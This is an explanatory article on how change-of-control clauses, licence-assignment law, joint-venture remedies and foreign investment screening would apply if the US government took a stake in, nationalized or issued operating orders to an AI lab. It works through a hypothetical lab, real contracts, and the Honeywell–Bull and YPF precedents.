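# Change-of-control clauses and foreign investment screening if the US government nationalized an AI lab

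## What would a US takeover of an AI lab look like, and what do the labs hold abroad?

A government nationalizes a private company when it takes ownership or lasting control of it, by statute, purchase or compulsion. The United States had not done this to any AI lab by December 2026, but the idea came up repeatedly that year. A senator drafted a bill, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, floated the idea of offering shares, and reporters asked President Trump about it directly. The American debate was mostly about who should profit from AI and who should steer it. But the large labs also own companies abroad, share ventures with foreign partners and run their models on computers in other countries. If Washington took control of a lab's parent company, those partners and the governments of those countries would be dealing with a company controlled by the US government, and some of them would have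 legal means to object.

### Groups, clauses and screening

What people call "a company" is usually a group of separate legal persons. Investors own the parent company, which owns subsidiaries, each registered under the law of a particular country. The parent may also own a joint venture company together with a partner, often half each. Subsidiaries and joint ventures outside the home country are the group's foreign affiliates. Everything else the group has abroad is held by contract, such as a licence to use someone's technology, a lease, or an agreement to rent computing.

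If a government takes shares in the parent, the British subsidiary still has the same shareholder on its register, and each contract still has the same two parties. The government has only an indirect holding in the subsidiary, meaning an interest that runs through one or more other companies. An anti-assignment clause, which bars a party from transferring the contract to someone else without consent, may therefore do little for a foreign partner, because the lab has transferred nothing. A change-of-control clause is meant for this situation. It gives one party rights, such as termination, when control of the other party changes. Whether those rights apply depends largely on how the contract defines control.

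A host state, the country where the affiliate, data centre or contract partner is located, does not need a contract to intervene. Many host states have foreign investment screening, in which the government reviews foreign acquisitions, usually on security grounds, and can impose conditions or prohibit them. These reviews typically involve a foreign buyer purchasing a domestic firm. A US takeover of an AI lab would be more unusual because the affiliate would already be American-owned and would remain so, but its ultimate owner would become the US government.

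### Taking the shares

The simplest route is an act of Congress that takes every share and pays the owners. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for seized property but does not otherwise limit what the government can seize, including company stock. A president acting alone would have a weaker legal case. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and Porcaro thinks a lab's shareholders might make the same argument.

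Taking a whole company is also expensive. In Porcaro's toy example, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them costs $200 million, while taking 51%, enough to hire and fire the board, costs $102 million. At some labs, an even smaller stake carries control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for that sale, describe two special classes of stock with no economic rights. Class T, which a trust holds, elects a majority of the directors. Class F is a single share for a company the co-founders own, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Porcaro suggests that the government might seize only these control shares, and might owe far less for them than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to go public. The approach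 would be novel, and Porcaro concedes that a court might view it with skepticism.

That variant would be awkward for a foreign partner or regulator because the government would gain complete control of the company while almost every share stayed with its present owner. Under a contract or screening law that measures shareholdings, almost nothing would have changed, whereas control would have changed completely under one that measures votes or the power to appoint directors. This is an inference from Anthropic's share structure, since no court or regulator has faced the case.

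### Taxing in stock: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released on 18 June 2026, would take half of each company through a tax paid in the company's own stock. The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. "AI business" here covers data centres, chips and other computing hardware, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

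The tax is set so that the Treasury ends up with 50% of all outstanding equity. The company must issue new shares to the Treasury, regardless of its charter. The number of new shares must equal the number already outstanding, so a company with 100 shares issues another 100, which halves the existing owners' stake. The same tax applies to later share issues, including stock for employees, which keeps the government's stake at half. Senator Bernie Sanders's office put the value of the resulting fund at $7 trillion.

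The Treasury would receive its half of the stock class by class, in proportion to the existing shares, which matters for labs with unusual share structures. Applied to Anthropic (again an inference), the rule would require the company to create a second Class F share and double the Class T stock. Washington would then hold half the general stockholder votes and half of the class that elects most of the board, so neither the government nor the trust could fill those seats alone. At OpenAI, according to Porcaro, a nonprofit with 26% of the stock appoints the whole board. The bill's effect there would depend on whether that right belongs to a class of shares or rests on something else.

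A new seven-member body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the votes. The President would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to elect as many of its own representatives to each board as its shares allow. Those representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interest. Sanders had promised the government "equal representation" in the boardroom in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but the bill does not guarantee it.

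With a stake of exactly 50%, the government could block any resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one alone, and it would not meet the many legal tests of control that require more than 50%. However, the bill's penalty for underpayment replaces the 50% figure with 60%, so a company that withheld shares could end up giving the government an outright majority.

The bill would also require each AI company to separate itself from other lines of business within 90 days of enactment. Among other restrictions, the company could not take part in a joint venture with any entity that is not itself an AI company under the bill, and the text makes no exception for ventures outside the United States. A lab could not easily escape the bill by moving its headquarters abroad. The bill would treat a relocated company as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders kept more than half the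 stock, or if its group had significant American business and was still managed from the United States, with an exception for groups that do substantial business in the new home country.

### Negotiated stakes and golden shares

OpenAI's own proposal, floated in July 2026, was much smaller. It would give the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary, and the hope was that other labs would hand over similar stakes. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* had reported in June that the discussions centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, and that the legal mechanism was unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while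 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use them for "Trump Accounts", according to Fortune (2026). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that no federal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

A government can also bargain for a golden share, a special share that lets it veto listed decisions without owning a majority. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, with vetoes over such things as moving the headquarters or closing plants. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute count that Washington had interests in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026 through equity, warrants and golden shares. No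 general rule can settle whether a golden share in an AI lab would amount to control, because a veto over selling the company is very different from a veto over which countries it may serve.

### The Intel stake

The best evidence of what Washington asks for when it negotiates is its August 2025 deal with Intel, the chipmaker. Intel was already due federal grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and the Commerce Department made their release conditional on receiving stock. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, puts the total at $8.87 billion, made up of $5.695 billion in accelerated grants and $3.175 billion under a separate programme called Secure Enclave. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, with about 274.6 million issued at closing and the rest held in escrow until the Secure Enclave money arrives. That works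 out at $20.47 a share, for what Intel described as a 9.9% stake.

The voting terms are tame. The department takes no board seat. It must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, and against any proposal the board does not recommend, unless the law requires otherwise. It regains a free vote on three subjects:

- any action that would breach the agreement or the warrants;
- any move to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
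- anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

The department also received five-year warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

On these terms, the US government cannot use its shares to direct Intel. Intel still warned investors that having the government as a significant stockholder could bring additional restrictions in other countries, including under foreign subsidy laws. Sales outside the United States made up 76% of its 2024 revenue. The government's stake in Intel is passive and under 10%, so government ownership of half or all of an AI lab would warrant a much stronger warning.

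The government's Intel stake did very well as an investment, which helps explain the appetite for more. It was worth over $50 billion by May 2026, when Trump said the government "should have asked for more", according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2026). The same method may not work for AI labs, because the Intel shares came under the CHIPS Act and a deal with the labs would likely need an act of Congress, as Axios noted.

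### Commanding without owning

An operating order is a government command about how a company runs or whom it serves, in which the government takes no shares. The usual model is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute whose main powers depend on periodic renewal by Congress. It lets the President require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. An AI lab might have to give federal work priority in using its computing capacity.

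Anthropic has already experienced something similar under a different legal power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions and the models returned. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes this account to Anthropic's prospectus. Customers abroad lost the service although no ownership or voting rights had changed, so an ordinary change-of-control clause would not have helped them.

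### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

None of the share proposals had much momentum by the autumn. The Sanders bill had no number when it appeared, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In June, Trump had spoken warmly of a "partnership" with the AI companies. In an interview TIME published on 1 October, he said no when asked whether he would nationalize the leading labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports both answers and adds that Anthropic and the administration had each denied discussing a stake in that company. Full nationalization therefore looked unlikely and a minority stake looked possible, while an operating order looked closest to what Washington had already done.

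Accounts differ on how fully Anthropic warned its investors about a takeover. Porcaro wrote that the S-1 may omit the risk of a government seizure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) groups the filing's political risks under a heading that includes "possible nationalization". The milder warnings are less in doubt. Anthropic told investors that actions like the June restrictions could recur and that its stance on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

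### What the labs hold abroad

AI companies' foreign interests take a few familiar legal forms. Some are wholly owned, such as DeepMind, the London research company that Google bought in 2014 and that is still part of Google's parent, Alphabet. Others are joint ventures, like the one OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in February 2025 to sell AI services to Japanese businesses, with each owning half. A third form is computing capacity that someone else builds and owns, as in the Abu Dhabi data-centre project that OpenAI announced with the Emirati firm G42 in May 2025.

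Computing contracts are probably the largest item by value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion worldwide, with no breakdown by country. A lab can therefore depend heavily on a foreign site in which it owns no shares. The host government's power over company acquisitions may have little effect there, but the supplier's contract matters a great deal.

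### A worked example

Consider an imaginary lab whose parent is a Delaware company, as Anthropic is. It has four interests outside its own walls:

- **The UK company.** The parent owns 100% of a research company in Britain.
- **The EU joint venture.** The parent owns 50% of a company that runs a data centre in an EU country. A local partner owns the other half.
- **The licence.** A third party licenses to the parent a technology that its models cannot run without.
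- **The Gulf contract.** The parent rents computing from a supplier in a Gulf state and owns nothing there.

Washington might approach this parent by any of four routes.

| Route | What Washington holds in the parent | Who decides at the parent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% stake | 5% of the shares and votes, no board seat | The existing board, with Washington voting alongside it on Intel's terms |
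| 50% of the votes | Half of every class of share, on the terms of the Sanders bill | Neither side alone; Washington can block, and fills the seats its shares allow |
| All shares by statute | Every share, in return for compensation | Washington, through a board it elects |
| Operating order | No shares | The existing owners and board, within the limits of the command |

A golden share has no row of its own because its effect would depend on the vetoes written into it. With few vetoes it would resemble the 5% stake, and with many it could come close to the 50% route.

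The 50% route could disrupt the EU joint venture before anyone in Europe acted. If the local partner were an electricity company or a property fund, the Sanders bill's rule on joint ventures would require the parent to leave the venture within 90 days. If the partner earned more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, it would count as an AI company under the bill, and the venture could survive. The partner would then co-own the venture with a parent half-owned by the US Treasury, and would have good reason to check the change-of-control terms in its shareholders' agreement.

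## When does a government takeover count as a change of control under a contract?

The local partner in that example would first check the definitions in its change-of-control clause, which determine whether a government takeover counts. Lawyers tend to write these definitions with a commercial buyer in mind. The published examples mostly define control by voting power, so they would usually cover a government that took every share but not one that took a small stake or only gave orders. For cases in between, the answer can depend on a single word in the definition.

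### A clause taken apart

AMD and Intel, rival makers of computer processors, agreed in 2009 to let each other use their patents. Under AMD and Intel's *Patent Cross License Agreement* (2009), the whole arrangement ends automatically if either company undergoes a "Change of Control". It is a good text to start from because the US government has since become an Intel shareholder. The definition covers these events:

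- A person or group acquires more than 50% of the votes for directors, or a right to more than 50% of the profits or losses.
- The company merges or reorganizes with an acquirer, and its former shareholders end up with less than 50% of the votes.
- The company sells all or substantially all of its assets.

The percentages matter only if a government counts as a "person" under the contract. AMD and Intel's definition covers human beings, companies, partnerships and every other "legal entity recognized in any jurisdiction in the world", but it does not mention governments. The United States can own property, sign contracts and sue, so it probably counts as a legal entity, though a party that wanted to keep the contract in force could dispute this. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*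 (2019). That presumption concerns what Congress meant, so it should carry less weight for a private contract with its own broad definition.

Drafters can avoid the argument by using the definition of "person" in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which includes governments and their agencies. AMD and Intel took only the idea of a "group" from the rules under that law. Holders who agree to vote together count as one holder, so a government with 45% and a friendly investor with 6% could together exceed the threshold.

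Whether a takeover counts also depends on the clause's verbs. Someone who "acquires" votes may have bought them or taken them by force of law, so the first event fits a compulsory taking well. The asset test requires that the company "sells". If Congress took a lab's data centres and models but not its shares, the lab would have sold nothing in the ordinary sense, and the other party would have to argue that a taking with compensation is a forced sale.

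AMD and Intel defined "Control" separately in the same agreement, to determine which companies belong to each group. Holding "at least fifty percent" of a company meets that definition, as does being able to elect half its board. A government that held exactly half of Intel would therefore control it under this definition without having caused a change of control under the other.

A clause based on voting power must also specify which votes count. If the US government seized only Anthropic's Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general stockholder votes, it would probably have control under a clause that refers simply to a majority of voting interests. The AMD–Intel wording is based on votes for directors, so Class T matters more because it elects most of the board. But lawyers could argue either way about whether a right to elect most of the directors amounts to "more than fifty percent"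 of the voting power in their election.

Often the party to a contract is a subsidiary, so a takeover of the parent happens one or more levels above it. For example, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an Anthropic subsidiary that leases equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom, while the parent issues notes to Broadcom to cover the quarterly fees. Nationalizing Anthropic would not trigger a change-of-control clause in such a lease if the clause covered only transfers of the subsidiary's own shares, but it would if the clause covered "direct or indirect" ownership.

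Common exceptions to change-of-control clauses cover internal reorganizations and public share offerings. AMD and Intel agreed on an exception for certain acquisitions of voting stock, but blacked out its conditions in the public copy. The exception applies to the voting test and does not mention the profits test. A government that took every share would gain all the profits as well as all the votes, so the exception might not save the licence even if the takeover met the hidden conditions.

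### Does Washington's Intel stake reach the threshold?

The US government's 9.9% stake in Intel falls far short of a majority. Exercising all its warrants would raise the stake to roughly 15%, assuming Intel issued no other shares. The purchase was neither a merger nor a sale of Intel's assets, and the stake's passive voting terms also suggest that control did not change.

A government majority stake in Intel, by contrast, would end the licences without any action by AMD. AMD told investors in a 2009 summary that a change of control at either company ends both companies' licences. AMD would therefore lose its rights to Intel's patents too, and might prefer to negotiate a new agreement. It would be in a stronger position if the clause let it choose whether to end the licences.

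### Why a bar on assignment usually does not help

Some contracts have an anti-assignment clause but do not mention change of control. The best-known American case holding that such a clause does not cover a change of owner involved a merger, where that conclusion is harder to reach than in a plain transfer of shares.

Faegre Drinker's *Will Your Intellectual Property Rights Survive Your Merger* describes two kinds of merger in which the target company ceases to exist because either the buyer or a shell company owned by the buyer absorbs it. In a reverse triangular merger, the shell merges into the target, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary. Roche, the Swiss healthcare group, bought BioVeris this way in 2007, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Reverse Triangular Mergers Do Not Trigger*. Meso Scale Diagnostics, which claimed rights in the same technology,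 argued that the merger broke a clause that barred assigning BioVeris's rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent.

In *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery reasoned that a merger generally does not assign what the surviving company owned beforehand and still owns afterwards. The law firm BakerHostetler quotes this passage and compares a reverse triangular merger to a stock purchase. By the same reasoning, a statute that moved a parent's shares to the Treasury should not assign the parent's contracts either, though this is an inference, because the case involved no government.

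A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991). Oracle's competitor Sybase used a reverse triangular merger to buy a small software firm that held an Oracle licence. The firm still existed after the merger, but the court treated the licence as transferred and held that Oracle's consent was necessary. The Delaware judge declined to follow that decision (Grossbauer 2013, *Delaware Finds Reverse Triangular Mergers Aren't Assignments*). ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, calls the California ruling "particularly surprising" and warns of trouble where the surviving company competes with the licensor.

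*SQL Solutions* is a trial-court decision and does not bind other judges, but a licensor can still cite it, especially under California law. For most contracts, the Delaware view looks safer. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent* concludes that non-assignment clauses have limits. A foreign partner that cares who owns the lab therefore needs a change-of-control clause as well.

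### Why patent and software licences are stricter

A party can normally transfer its rights under a contract unless the contract forbids it, but American courts generally hold that the holder of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence cannot transfer it unless the licensor agrees. The rule protects the licensor's choice of who may use its technology, since a freely transferable licence could end up with its strongest competitor. AMD and Intel recorded in their agreement that each had relied on the other's "particular skills and business qualities", and that US patent law prohibits assignment without the licensor's consent.

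Courts can apply the rule strictly even where no outsider has bought anything. In *Cincom v. Novelis* (2009), Novelis had reorganized itself through internal mergers and kept using Cincom's software. The appeals court treated the mergers as a prohibited transfer of the licence. Novelis relied on Ohio's merger statute, which lawmakers had reworded to match a model law under which a merger transfers nothing. The court called that amendment "cosmetic", as Lorman's *Licenses Do Not Automatically Transfer in the Merger or Sale* recounts, and held that any other legal entity needed Cincom's prior approval to hold the licence.

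BioVeris survived its merger in *Meso Scale*, while the original licence holder in *Cincom* did not. The same distinction would matter if Congress nationalized a lab. If it took the shares, the lab would remain the same legal entity and would probably keep its licences, though a change-of-control clause or a court following *SQL Solutions* could change that. If it merged the lab into a new federal corporation or moved the assets to an agency, a different entity would be using the licensed technology. A licensor could then rely on *Cincom* even without a change-of-control clause.

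### What AI companies have signed

Computing contracts matter most for the labs, and a few American ones are public. One is the *Master Services Agreement* signed in May 2025 between OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips. It defines control as "direct or indirect ownership or control of more than 50% of the voting interests". Because indirect ownership or control counts, a takeover of OpenAI's parent would be a change of control over the subsidiary that signed.

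Under the published text, however, that change would give CoreWeave no right to object. Under the agreement, the "Customer's consent to any change of Control" must not be unreasonably withheld. The customer is OpenAI, so this provision appears to protect OpenAI against a new owner at CoreWeave. No published term gives CoreWeave a matching right, although the companies redacted the sentence just before the consent provision. The assignment clause would not help CoreWeave either, because it allows each party to transfer the whole agreement without consent in connection with a merger or acquisition. A foreign supplier that had accepted the same terms would have to keep serving a nationalized lab.

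The definitions could also widen the government's access to computing. CoreWeave must provide its services to OpenAI's affiliates if OpenAI asks, and an affiliate is "any entity" that directly or indirectly controls OpenAI. OpenAI may also assign the entire agreement to an affiliate without consent. If the US government is an "entity", a majority takeover would make it an affiliate, and federal agencies might be able to use the computing or take over the contract. A court might resist that reading because neither company probably had it in mind, but a supplier in the Gulf would want to rule it out. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta goes further in one respect by including Meta's affiliates in the definition of "Customer".

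Other parts of the OpenAI contract would cover an operating order. CoreWeave may suspend service for as long as a binding demand from its own regulator requires. Both companies are also excused for failures caused by "government actions or restrictions" that they could not reasonably avoid, and OpenAI may cancel the affected order if the failure lasts 30 days. Payment is not excused, so if the US government told OpenAI to stop using a site, OpenAI would still owe CoreWeave for the services CoreWeave performed.

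AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as it meets certain conditions. The published text has no change-of-control clause. OpenAI generally needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant, but not to transfer it to its "ultimate parent entity" or that parent's subsidiaries. If the US government took the shares in OpenAI, the warrant would stay with OpenAI, and the government would indirectly hold a right to a large block of AMD stock. AMD blacked out the conditions for exercising the warrant and a list of people who may not receive the shares without AMD's consent, so those passages could contain a relevant limit.

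The main supply contract behind the warrant could also contain a change-of-control clause. AMD (2025) listed the warrant and a related agreement on registering the shares as exhibits to its October 2025 filing, but not the supply contract. Anthropic disclosed more in its October 2026 filing, including financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. According to Rijo, large parts of these are also blacked out, under a rule that lets a company omit information it treats as confidential and immaterial. So if a published contract shows no change-of-control clause, that is only weak evidence that the parties didn't agree to one.

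### The four routes under two clauses

The imaginary lab's partners might have either of two common clauses in their contracts. One applies when any person gains more than 50% of the parent's votes, directly or indirectly. The other applies when any person gains the power to direct the parent's "management and policies", whether through shares, by contract "or otherwise". The wording of the second clause comes from Rule 405 under US securities law. AMD's warrant uses that rule to define affiliates. The table assumes the government counts as a person.

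| Route | More than 50% of the votes | Power to direct management |
|---|---|---|
| 5% stake | No | No, on Intel's voting terms |
| 50% of the votes | No at exactly 50%; yes at 60% | Disputable |
| All shares by statute | Yes | Yes |
| Operating order | No | Possibly, if the order is broad and lasting |

The Sanders bill's stake of exactly 50% would fall just short of the first threshold. It would not meet the AMD–Intel merger test either, because the old shareholders would keep 50% and the test requires them to keep less than that. The bill's 60% penalty would cross the first threshold, and so would an agreement to vote with another shareholder if the clause covers groups.

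Under the second clause, the lab could argue that a government that can block decisions but not make them does not direct anything. Its partner would have a good reply if the lab were publicly traded, because many shareholders in public companies never vote. If a fifth of the other shares went unvoted, the government's 50% stake would carry 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about 56%, enough to win most ordinary votes. A charter like Anthropic's, with a separate class of stock for electing directors, would weaken that reply.

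The operating order is a harder case. The partner would rely on "or otherwise", since the government can direct a company as effectively through a legal order as through a block of shares. The lab would answer that governments give companies binding orders all the time, and that an export rule doesn't put the Commerce Department in control of every exporter. A court would probably ask how much of the business the order covers and for how long. The June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models were temporary and left the rest of the business to its managers, so they would probably not amount to control. An order that put officials inside the lab to approve its customers and research plans could well do so, even if no shares changed hands. A golden share raises a similar question, because a few vetoes only block decisions, but a long list of them may leave the board with little to decide.

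The results for the lab's foreign contracts would vary widely. If the lab's licence copied the AMD–Intel terms, a statute taking all the shares would end the licence at once, but an operating order would leave it in force. If the Gulf contract copied CoreWeave's published terms, none of the four routes would give the supplier a change-of-control right. The joint venture partner would do best with the second clause, if it covers the parent as well as the joint venture company.

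### Wording that would settle the doubt

Some lawyers already advise companies to check for state involvement. After the Intel deal, the British law firm TLT recommended in TLT's *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent* that multinationals review their licences and joint ventures for exposure to "state-owned or state influenced entities". State influence can begin well below 50%, so a partner that worries about it needs an express trigger for state control. One possible version, written here for illustration, would be:

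> A change of control occurs if a government, or anyone acting for it, does any of the following by any means, including legislation: (a) acquires 25% or more of the votes in a party or in any company above it; (b) gains the right to appoint half or more of the directors of any such company; or (c) directs, for more than 60 days, whom a party may serve or how it may use its computing capacity.

The opening words prevent a dispute over the word "person" and cover a compulsory taking. Part (a) applies up the ownership chain and covers the 50% route but not a 5% stake. Part (b) covers control shares such as Anthropic's Class T, and part (c) covers operating orders. A partner that objected to any state shareholding could lower the 25% figure, but it might then lose a contract over a passive stake that changed nothing in practice.

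A lab would probably resist part (c), because an ordinary export rule could trigger it. It might accept a narrower version limited to orders that stop the lab from performing the contract. If the clause were mutual, it could also apply to the partner, since many large investors in Gulf computing are state-owned. It would then need an exception for government holdings that both sides knew about when they signed.

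A supplier can avoid most of these problems if it can negotiate a right to end the contract for any reason. The computing deal between SpaceX and Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, has a 90-day termination clause that either side can use, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX could therefore end the deal without proving that anyone had taken control of Anthropic. But either side could also end it when nothing has changed, and PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other computers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

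## What can a foreign partner do once the clause is triggered, and can Washington override it?

Once a change-of-control clause is triggered, the foreign partner's remedies depend on its contract and vary considerably in value. Washington could try to cancel them by statute, but whether that worked would depend mainly on which country's law governs the contract and where the partner can sue.

### The usual remedies

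The simplest remedy is to end the contract. This suits a technology licensor better than a data-centre owner, because the licensor loses only its fees, while the owner loses a tenant and still has to pay for the building. Either may prefer to use the right to terminate as a bargaining tool, since a lab will pay something to keep a technology or site that it can't quickly replace.

A consent right requires the lab to get the partner's approval before control changes. It works well against a commercial buyer, who will usually refuse to close the purchase until the partner approves. If Congress nationalized the lab, it would have no reason to wait for that approval. The partner could then claim damages for breach, but it would have trouble proving a loss if the lab kept paying its bills.

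Joint venture agreements often include a put option, which lets the partner make the lab buy the partner's share, or a call option, which lets the partner buy the lab's. Milder terms remove the lab's board seats or end its exclusivity, so that the venture can sell computing to the lab's rivals. A partner worried about security might care most about removing the lab's directors, because directors see the venture's confidential information.

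Lenders usually want their money back early. Many corporate bonds let holders sell them back to the company at 101% of face value after a change of control, so a group with €10 billion of such bonds might have to find €10.1 billion within a few months. If it failed to pay, cross-default clauses could let its other lenders demand repayment too. But government backing might push the bonds' market price above 101%, and then most holders would keep them.

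### Buying out half of a joint venture

Suppose English law governs the shareholders' agreement for the imaginary lab's EU data-centre venture, and the agreement treats a takeover of either owner's parent as a default. The other owner may then buy the defaulter's half at 80% of its fair value. The venture owes €800 million, and the owners disagree about what the business is worth.

| | Lab's valuer | Independent expert | Partner's valuer |
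|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the business | €3.0 billion | €2.4 billion | €2.0 billion |
| Value of all the shares, after debt | €2.2 billion | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Value of the lab's half | €1.1 billion | €800 million | €600 million |
| Price at 80% | €880 million | €640 million | €480 million |

On the expert's figures, the discount costs the lab €160 million. The disagreement over value amounts to €400 million, so the valuation rules matter more than the discount. The lab's valuer might assume the lab will keep renting the data centre for ten years, while the partner's valuer assumes it will leave. A good agreement specifies which assumption to use, fixes the valuation date and makes the expert's decision final.

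The lab could also challenge the discount as a penalty. English courts refuse to enforce a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. In *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause that let a buyer take a seller's remaining shares at a reduced price because he broke a promise not to compete. A partner has an obvious interest in choosing its co-owner, so a 20% discount would probably survive. The penalty rule applies only to breaches, so the partner would be safer still if the agreement described the takeover as an event that triggers an option rather than a default.

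A partner that would rather leave needs a put option. By the expert's figures, it would be owed €800 million for its half at full value, but it would have to collect that money from a lab that Washington now controls.

### Honeywell and the French nationalizations

Honeywell, an American company, was in this position in 1982. It owned 47% of CII-Honeywell Bull, a French computer maker, and Compagnie des Machines Bull owned the other 53%. Saint-Gobain, a glass and building-materials group, had controlled Bull since 1980. France's new Socialist government proposed a law to take all the shares of the parent companies of five industrial groups, including Saint-Gobain. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission spéciale* (Fourcade, Chérioux and Dailly, 1981) explained that the government planned to deal with CII-Honeywell Bull separately. The state became Honeywell's partner by taking over Saint-Gobain,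 two levels above CII-Honeywell Bull, much as Washington would become a partner in a lab's foreign ventures by taking over the lab.

Saint-Gobain's nationalization gave Honeywell the right to demand a buyout of its 47% stake, according to a 1985 report by the French Sénat. Brooks (1981), in *Socialists Plan to Nationalize France's Largest Industries*, put the contract price at about $250 million, well above the whole company's capitalization, and said this price made the government hesitate. A Socialist Party spokesman suggested leaving Honeywell's share alone if it would work with the state. France also had reason to be cautious because the company depended on Honeywell for all its technology, and most of the goods it sold came from American factories.

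The two sides settled on 21 April 1982. Bull bought 27.1% of the company for $150 million, and Honeywell kept 19.9%. If Brooks's $250 million was the price of the full 47%, 27.1% would have been worth about $144 million, so Honeywell received roughly the contract price for the part it sold.

Honeywell did even better on its technology. Bull could keep using Honeywell's licences but now had to pay for them, with a guaranteed minimum for five years. The Sénat put these payments at about $160 million up to 1987, more than Honeywell got for the shares, and questioned whether the new terms were worth it when Honeywell's own computer business looked fragile. The share price was fixed in dollars, and by the time Bull paid in June, the dollar had risen from 6.10 to 6.80 francs, which raised the cost to 1,026 million francs. To help fund the purchase, Saint-Gobain had to give Bull 520 million francs,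 which Saint-Gobain wrote off immediately.

Honeywell's stake later fell to 3% because the company did not take part in new share issues, but the two companies stayed close. In 1987, according to Martin's *Compagnie Des Machines Bull S.A.*, Bull bought 42.5% of Honeywell's own computer business.

France's parliament could have tried to cancel Honeywell's exit right. The government negotiated instead, partly to reassure foreign investors and partly because it needed the technology. An AI lab's partners would often have less leverage than Honeywell did. In the EU joint venture, the nationalized side would own the models, and the local partner would have the site and the power supply. The partner could still be in a strong position if computing capacity were scarce, since it could rent the site to another lab.

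### YPF and the $16.1 billion judgment

The minority shareholders of YPF, Argentina's largest oil company, also had an exit right, but they have not managed to enforce it. When Argentina privatized YPF in the early 1990s, the company's bylaws required anyone who took control, including the state, to make a tender offer to buy out the other shareholders. In 2012 Argentina expropriated a 51% stake from the Spanish company Repsol without making that offer.

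Petersen, a group that held a large minority stake, depended on YPF's dividends to pay its debts. When the dividends stopped after the expropriation, Petersen sought bankruptcy protection in Spain. According to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day*, a subsidiary of Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits for profit, bought most of the claim in the bankruptcy. Petersen and another investor, Eton Park, then sued in New York.

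Argentina first claimed state immunity, the rule that limits when one state can be sued in another's courts, but lost that argument in 2018. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, accepted that expropriation is a sovereign act but treated the promise to make a tender offer as a separate commercial obligation. In 2023 the trial judge, Loretta Preska, awarded the investors $16.1 billion, the largest judgment against a foreign state in a US court. Petersen's part was $7.5 billion in damages and $6.9 billion in interest, and Burford stood to receive about $10 billion of it.

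The Second Circuit reversed the judgment on 27 March 2026 by two votes to one, as Wolters Kluwer's *Is the YPF Case a Wake-up Call for Funders and Investors?* notes. Argentine law governed the bylaws, and the majority found two separate reasons why the claim failed under it. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Vacates $16.1 Billion Judgment in Long‑Running Litigation Against Argentina* (2026) sets them out:

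- The bylaws did not create obligations between one shareholder and another of the kind that could support a claim for contract damages.
- Even if they did, Argentina's public law on expropriation ruled out that remedy, because it limits private claims that would "impede" an expropriation or its effects.

The court also held that YPF itself did not owe the investors what they claimed under the bylaws, according to Debevoise (2026), a law firm on the winning side.

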